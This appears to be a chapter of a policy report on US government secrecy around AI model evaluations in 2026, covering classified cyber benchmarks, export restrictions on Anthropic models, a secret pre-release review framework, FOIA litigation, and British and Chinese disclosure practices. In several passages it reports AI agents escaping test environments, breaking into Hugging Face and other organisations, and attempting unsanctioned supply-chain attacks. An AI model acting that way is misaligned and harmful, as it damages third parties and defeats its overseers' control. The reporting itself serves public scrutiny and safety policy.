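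Testers can protect the questions without classifying the whole process. Sanders called the classified process "unusual" because evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish results and methods, including for cyber risks. UK AISI had just published Mythos Preview's scores, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the weaknesses of the test, without giving enough detail for anyone to copy an attack.

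Sanders also explained why the threshold needs outside scrutiny. A fixed threshold will cover more and more models as developers improve them, while a rising one can cover only the most advanced. An agency may face this choice quickly. If the threshold had been completing "The Last Ones" in British tests, only Mythos Preview would have passed in April, but GPT-5.5 would also have passed by May. When the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether an agency raised it for a good reason, such as better defences, or because a favoured company had complained.

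As a partial remedy, the agencies could use hashes, as Anthropic has. They could publish a hash of the document that defines the threshold, adding random text to the document before hashing it so that nobody could guess the contents. After declassification, anyone could check whether officials had changed the document. This would not show whether the original threshold was sensible, and it would help only if the document became public while people still cared about it.

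Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. An error like the ten-point discrepancy in the joint report on o1 could put a model on the wrong side of a classified threshold, and few people would be able to catch it.

Hickok also worried that nobody outside the executive branch would supervise the process. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Members of a developer's staff who lack security clearances might not learn the result either. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider who should develop the benchmark and with what resources, since the order specifies neither.

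The same analysts also warned that when agencies collect sensitive details about many companies' models, their computers become a more attractive target for hackers. Classification can limit who reads this information, but it doesn't make the information less valuable to hackers.

The NSA has the expertise to act as judge, but its two missions can conflict. It breaks into computers to gather foreign intelligence, and it also defends computers from attack. An unrepaired software flaw can help it spy while endangering the computers it is supposed to defend. No evidence suggests that the NSA planned to misuse the process, but a foreign government would have reason to wonder whether an assessment served American spies or the software's users.

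Remler warned that putting an intelligence agency in this position might send the wrong message to allies and partners considering American technology. Chilukuri added that Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States, had received access to Mythos only that week. The order does not say whether allies count as trusted partners, so secret testing could leave an ally dependent on Washington both for warning about a model and for the model it needs to defend itself.

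Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted the NSA's role but defended CAISI's publications. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help outside researchers build better tests. He also credited CAISI with showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and warning businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

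Budd's case for publishing is strongest for reports on Chinese open-weight models, which China can test for itself. But it rests partly on the reports' value in promoting American technology, which would not justify publishing a report that an American model was dangerous or that a Chinese one had pulled ahead. The better reason to publish those reports is that people who use the models or defend networks need the findings.

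A reasonable compromise would have been to classify the test questions and any working exploits, and to publish the general method, the scope of the test and a summary of the results. The order allows the agencies to publish this information but does not require them to.

### The June export restrictions

The government's most forceful action that month did not depend on the new process. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted groups and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the government ordered the company to block both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could comply only by shutting the models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon had reportedly warned the White House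 about a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the shutdown decision, according to Transformer, which describes it as the result of a struggle for influence among officials, business leaders and Sacks. The centre had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. But no agency or company has a legal duty to follow CAISI's advice. The centre also had only about $15 million to spend that year, roughly a sixth of UK AISI's funding.

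The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) gives the likely legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power for chips, but never so broadly. The ban on mandatory licensing in Trump's June order did not prevent this, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. An administration official told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

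The shutdown also affected the government's own testers and defenders. The NSA lost access to the newest version of Mythos (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). On 26 June the administration let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, but had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The agencies still had a month to finish the classified benchmark.

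## July to December 2026: A secret review framework and the fight to see it

On 23 July 2026, six weeks after officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, CAISI and UK AISI published the results of a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot AI had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes could therefore tell network defenders about its capabilities a few days before anyone could download it.

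### The joint test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the institutes' two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model tries to crash the program, then read and write its memory, and finally run code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

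The other test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to take over. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one takeover. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The ExploitBench result is more certain, because luck could hardly explain a difference between none and 20 out of 41.

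The institutes called their findings preliminary. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests, so the model's position on CAISI's chart of overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone. "The Last Ones" was also deliberately built with a route through it and has no active defenders. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

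As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without the safeguards that customers face, so the scores may overstate the gap between those models and Kimi K3 for a criminal. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from working on exploits or attacking the simulated network. Moonshot later released the model's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

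### Publishing about rivals, withholding at home

The June instruction moved evaluation results from public disclosure into internal government channels, according to Mahasenan (2026) in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. CAISI's publications since then suggest that the restriction applied mainly to American models. NIST reports that CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed two weeks later. NIST's list of CAISI publications also includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI wrote it after Z.ai released the model's weights, a release planned for late August. The list contains no evaluations of American models from the same months.

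The government was examining American models in this period. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. The Kimi K3 assessment does not name the strongest American models and gives mostly averages for them, whereas CAISI had named GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 when it compared them with GLM-5.2. Leaving out the names concealed little, because UK AISI had already published results for individual American models.

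Other evidence does not fit a policy of publicising rivals' weaknesses and hiding everything about American models:

- The imbalance is older than the June instruction. The last full evaluation of an American model in NIST's list comes from the joint tests of late 2024.
- CAISI stopped publishing one kind of result that made Chinese models look bad, their repetition of Communist Party narratives.
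- Some of the published findings were favourable to Chinese developers. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, NIST reports, although it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.
- Readers could still learn about American models from the comparisons in reports on Chinese ones.

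The way CAISI obtains models could explain much of the imbalance. American companies provide unreleased models under agreements that can restrict what the government discloses, whereas CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without such an agreement. But CAISI could test American models after their release and publish the scores, as it did in 2024, so its silence about them is partly a choice. The public evidence does not show whether officials made that choice to protect intelligence about American strength, to keep the companies cooperating or to avoid contradicting another agency.

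### What the companies saw

Trump's June order required agencies to produce a classified benchmark of cyber ability and a voluntary framework for companies to submit models for review, both by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The official did not say that the benchmark was complete, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote that it appeared to have missed its deadline.

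The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also took part, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that even the participating companies therefore had to rely largely on memory.

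People who had been briefed on the meetings described the main contents to Axios, which published them that week in Axios' *Scoop*:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment. Fewer employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
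- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.

One person told Axios the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may work for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose newest models are obviously at the frontier, but a smaller company cannot easily tell whether its model qualifies or what it would have to change to avoid review. The reported wording also seems broader than the June order, which based coverage on a test of cyber ability. If "national security risks" include biological weapons, officials may have widened the process without announcing it.

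At the meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing this late lets the government examine nearly the same product customers will get. But officials may learn about a dangerous ability long after the developer's staff have started using the model, and they would learn little about models that companies keep for internal use.

The framework has no process for telling the public about incidents that advanced models cause before release. This gap was conspicuous in August 2026. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then confirmed that its own models had broken into other organisations three times, Forlini notes. European law already requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

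Critics with different views objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" and said the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" that left outsiders unable to see the criteria or the reasons for a decision. It was also unclear whether any allied governments could become "trusted partners" with early access to models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

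Some parts of the framework may deserve protection. Details of how companies store unreleased models could help someone steal them, and a list of trusted partners would show hackers which organisations have access to the most powerful systems. There is much less reason to keep the basic rules secret, such as which models qualify and how a company asks for a review. About a dozen competing companies had seen them, and the press had published an outline within days. Foreign intelligence agencies could read that outline, so the people most affected by the secrecy were smaller developers, researchers and allies, who needed the exact terms.

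### Chinese open-weight models

The framework excludes the strongest Chinese models because they are open-weight. The American government probably lost little by excluding them, since Moonshot and Z.ai were unlikely to join a voluntary American process. But the government has no planned period in which to prepare defenders for such models.

GLM-5.3 shows how much depends on the developer. On 14 August Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai chose the length of the delay itself, and it was about half the maximum review period for a closed American model. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after releasing the model.

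A quick public test is the nearest substitute for an advance review of these models. The institutes published their first findings on Kimi K3 within seven days, so any organisation could use them, including rural hospitals that would never be trusted partners. American officials would have learned just as much about Moonshot's progress from a secret test, but those organisations would have had no warning.

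The exclusion also covers open-weight models from American companies, which could apparently publish a model's weights without the review. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. This is a good argument against restricting an open-weight model after release, but it also makes a review before release more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, whose developer can still add filters or withdraw it.

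### The freedom-of-information suit

On 7 August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests for the framework with four agencies. FOIA gives the public a right to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The agencies were the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the June directive against Anthropic's models.

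The group asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal basis for the process. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July under the same order. It accepted that the benchmark and its thresholds were classified and did not ask for them.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the framework was not classified. The June order describes the benchmark, but not the framework, as "classified". In early August, an unnamed White House official discussing the unpublished framework told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

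Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing, which an agency must grant or deny within ten days. The Cyber Director's office replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to find and review the records. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not reply in time, and the science office asked the group to submit its request another way. The group sued all four in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists a motion for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continued, among that day's filings.

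The group's main argument for speed was that the information would go out of date. Developers release frontier models every few weeks or months, so several could pass through the secret review before an ordinary lawsuit ended. The group contrasted the government's silence with what followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent account based on about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. Readers learned that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

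Outside researchers were already working on ways to prevent such an attack, but they could not tell whether the government's review tested for it. This is a persuasive reason to publish the scope of the tests. It is a much weaker reason to name the trusted partners, because their names would not help a researcher study why the agents misbehaved.

CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September. Five days later, in a joint report to the court, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month and that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

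### The reply of 30 October

On 30 October the Cyber Director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The accompanying Vaughn index, an agency's list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, contains three groups of records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

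| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

**Exemption 1** protects national security information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The government said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". By claiming this exemption, it asserted that the framework was classified, although one of its officials had spoken of unclassified material in August.

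The official may have been wrong or may have meant only part of the document, or the government may have classified the framework later. The Obama administration's order on classification allows officials to classify a record after someone has asked for it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. The phrase "grave damage" does not settle the question, because it matches neither the "serious damage" standard for Secret nor the "exceptionally grave damage" standard for Top Secret.

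The claim is also surprising for the emails to companies, because officials are not allowed to send classified information over ordinary email or to people without clearances. They may have used secure systems, or they may regard the partners' names as sensitive only when listed together. Either way, the government was asserting that the public could not safely learn who had early access to a commercial product.

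**Exemption 3** applies when another law forbids disclosure. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with officials. The Act could cover some of what a company submits about its model or customers. It less clearly covers a framework that the government wrote itself, unless the text includes such information.

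**Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Officials had drawn up the lists of trusted partners from customer lists that companies gave them in confidence. This exemption is probably the government's best argument for withholding the names, since a company's customer list is valuable to its competitors. The exemption would not justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners, and the government did not claim it for the framework.

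**Exemption 5** protects certain internal government communications. The government cited three privileges under it, covering presidential communications, discussions before a decision, and legal advice. These fit the draft order of 24 May quite well, because it includes an exchange with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and dates from three days after Trump cancelled the planned signing. The privilege for discussions before a decision fits the framework poorly, because the White House had called the framework complete and shown it to companies, but the presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover final documents.

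An agency must normally release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to describe how much of each document was exempt and where that material appeared. The government replied that it could separate nothing. This is difficult to accept for the whole framework, because under the June order, which is public, developers may ask whether a model is covered and may give the government access for up to 30 days. A document that puts those rules into practice very likely repeats some of them.

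The reply also left two requests largely unanswered. The index lists no terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. The government identified only one record on the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse, the draft order, and withheld it.

In early November, Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims in the court documents it had reviewed. A judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the release of any that do not qualify, but courts usually give considerable weight to an agency's judgement about national security. If the government's argument succeeds, officials will be able to classify the rules that determine who takes a test, as well as its questions and results.

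### CAISI without a permanent director

While White House officials kept the framework secret, CAISI, the civilian agency with the most experience of publishing tests, was losing its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head as well. NIST was still building publicly announced tests in the week when White House staff were finishing the framework. On 27 July it announced AI Technology Evaluation, a new platform that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

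On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about CAISI. He asked what had justified removing the centre's leaders, taking down information about its agreements with companies and blocking its reports, and requested answers by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

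Khanna also objected that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though Trump had told it to study them in his own Action Plan. This was true of the mid-2026 reports, but CAISI had already left these tests out of its DeepSeek V4 report in May, so the June instruction cannot be the original cause. The letter also cited a security researcher's finding that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. That was a stronger reason to keep publishing, because anyone who ran the model's weights might face the same problem.

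By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Cairncross was proposing a rival evaluation centre among the intelligence agencies. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

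The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its article, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two unnamed former officials. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. The article puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and less than the $15 million Transformer reported in June.

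The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. NIST's list includes the entry on GLM-5.3 and, under the centre's new name, guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. It also includes a draft on measuring the extra ability that AI gives people, open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Some of this guidance may have come out after the article. Outside testers can use published methods to improve their own work, but a hospital or a bank cannot learn from them what the newest American model can do.

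### The intelligence director and a Senate bill

In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as the administration's "AI czar" to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. The Washington Examiner reported that Clayton also leads a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In November, the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the force and asked a council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

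Clayton now both coordinates AI policy and heads the intelligence agencies, whose job includes estimating the strength of rivals. That gives Clayton an obvious reason to want the results of American tests alongside secret information about China. Officials in that position may be readier than NIST's scientists to treat a test result as part of a net assessment. However, the appointment does not make test results intelligence in any legal sense, and the White House has not said whether the force will see company test results or decide what to publish.

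A Senate bill, Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would replace the voluntary process with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. Companies could no longer keep a dangerous model out of the review, but the NSA, which uses software flaws for spying, would gain even more power over what others learn about those flaws.

The bill might nevertheless make the rules less secret. Congress would have to put at least the outline of a compulsory review into a public law, and a company facing a penalty could challenge the NSA's decision in court. The government has not disclosed the full rules of the voluntary framework or the legal authority behind them.

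## 2025 and 2026: What allies, rivals and the public can still learn

A month after the American government withheld every page of its review framework, Britain published a test of two of the strongest American models. So outsiders could still learn a lot about American AI in late 2026, but they often had to rely on another government, the companies or private testers.

### Britain's rule and its practice

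In February 2024 UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results. It would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of its tests. These exceptions could cover almost any finding, so the institute's past publications are a better guide to what it will disclose than its stated policy.

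The institute's first results, in May 2024, identified five models from "major labs" only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Readers could learn what such models could do but couldn't match a result to a company.

By 2026 AISI was naming models even when the findings were unflattering. In September it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack reaches its target by tampering with software or services the target relies on. In October AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack during the July incident in which AI agents under test acted against real organisations.

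The institute has been more guarded about biology. In early 2024 it reported that AI models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. That November it withheld its biology results for Claude. Two biology studies it published in October 2026 dealt mainly with protections. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works, though further training may undo the effect. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, any attempt to control access to those tools would be less effective.

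Britain's AISI also publishes comparisons that bear on national strength. In July 2026 it estimated that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

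The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains this openness by citing transparency, public understanding and trust, and the chance to show off the institute's technical work. The findings also go to national security partners and foreign counterparts, who presumably see more than the public does.

Britain probably finds publishing easier than the United States does because American companies own the strongest models Britain tests. A British report on GPT-6 Astra reveals nothing about British capability. But UK AISI depends on those companies for early access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them.

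### The report on Zero Energy

The 1 December 2026 report on Zero Energy, a simulated network, is the clearest example of what Britain will publish. Constantin reports that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The designers worked out in advance how an attacker might approach it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

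The network had no planted way in, so a model had to find a route that the designers had tried to close. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At the median cost of $168, all 12 runs would cost about $2,000, which many criminal groups could afford. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

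The public did not hear of this before the model's release. UK AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the British report followed about two weeks after that. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber ability at launch, so the report mainly added outside evidence for a warning from a company with a commercial interest in the model.

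The report is much less useful for comparing countries. All three models tested in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) come from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future, but for now a foreign analyst cannot use the results to rank Anthropic against OpenAI, or the United States against China.

The NCSC's role also matters for the American debate because it shows that a government can involve an intelligence agency in a test without keeping the whole result secret. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and it both helped with the test and warned the public. GCHQ may well hold related findings that it has not published.

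### What companies publish and what regulators receive

Companies also publish information about government tests, and they have disclosed more since the o1 system card of 2024. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a section on UK AISI's tests of whether the model would act against its instructions.

In the same month, according to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another technique, would have let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. By disclosing the flaws afterwards, the company told the public something about American testing that CAISI might not have published on its own.

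The companies decide how much of this to include, but two sets of rules from 2025 limit their discretion. California's SB 53 imposes the most requirements on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

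| Rules | What the company must publish | What it sends to officials in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | Its safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
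| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model, where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and model report, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Neither set of rules expressly requires a company to publish what a government tester found. SB 53 also allows a company to remove material to protect trade secrets, its own security, public safety or American national security. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. If the federal government classified a test result, readers might still learn from that description that something was missing.

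Under the European rules, officials in Brussels could receive a detailed account of an American model's dangerous abilities while the American public sees only a summary. The account would come from the company's own tests, however, because the company could not lawfully share a classified American result without permission.

### What China publishes

Chinese institutes also publish safety tests, including tests of American models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had developed a risk framework with Concordia AI, released an analysis of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of risk. The researchers set a yellow line for early warnings and a red line for unacceptable dangers. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow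 line.

The researchers set these thresholds themselves, so a model that was safe by a Chinese threshold might still have exceeded an American one. The models are also long out of date. But the analysis shows that Chinese and American researchers worried about many of the same abilities, including deception and self-replication. More recent Chinese warnings concern China's own products. In August 2026, for example, Z.ai warned about GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

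In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He made the comments in the journal of China's internet regulator and did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

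Outsiders cannot tell from the minister's warning whether a Chinese agency has tested either model. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a Chinese agency could not simply have bought access. Chen may have relied on intelligence, but in April Anthropic and UK AISI had published enough to support the claim. If he relied on those reports, China's top intelligence official learned from Western publications about a danger that his own agencies could not easily measure.

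China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, could cover some official tests. It protects matters that affect national security and interests and that only a limited group may know, and its categories include science and technology, defence and the work of the security services. This definition would easily cover a ministry's test of an unreleased Chinese model, but would be much harder to apply to an independent institute's test of a model on public sale. The revised law also tells agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. An official could therefore try to withhold an awkward test result without classifying it as a state secret.

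Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report software flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. It also forbids people to give unpublished details of flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese evaluation of an AI model found new flaws in widely used software, the researchers could tell the maker, but they could not lawfully share the unpublished details with a body such as UK AISI.

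### Reports and tests that countries share

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest attempt to reach a common view of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and UK AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. China is among the countries that have nominated advisers.

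The report can summarise only citable evidence, which excludes classified test results and companies' confidential ones. It also lags behind the models. The 2026 edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a government that relied on it alone would have missed that year's sharpest rise in hacking ability.

Government testers share their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the network of AI safety institutes. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. In July 2025 members jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practices.

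Institutes that test models in the same way can compare findings without exchanging the models. Shared methods also spare developers conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. But the network does not give every member access to the same results. In 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to share research findings and access to models with each other. Britain made a separate agreement with Australia in May 2026 to share research findings, and issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June.

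An ally with close ties to UK AISI can therefore learn much of what Britain finds out for itself. It cannot count on hearing what the United States tells Britain in confidence, because governments normally need the consent of whoever supplied such information before sharing it. Countries without a testing institute have to depend mostly on published reports.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned the public directly that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, as quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). That same month, US officials reportedly paused CAISI's reports, which could have helped others judge the warning.

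### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China does not belong to the testing network, so it needs another route for confidential warnings. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who argued that the safety talks would also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this argument too, and if they expect the Americans to use a safety meeting to gather intelligence, they have a reason to reveal less. Coe and Vaynman found a similar problem with arms inspections, which can fail when inspectors learn too much besides whether the other side is complying.

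On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Experts told Lim and Kok that the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses in cyber security, although American accusations of AI theft and general mistrust were obstacles. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

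President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the visit produced no formal AI agreement. But both governments announced that they would set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

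*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council wrote of AI and promised it "in November". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses the Chinese version. The White House may have written "Super Intelligence" only because Trump dislikes the term "AI", but the difference could matter if the two sides later disagreed about whether an incident with an ordinary model belonged in the channel.

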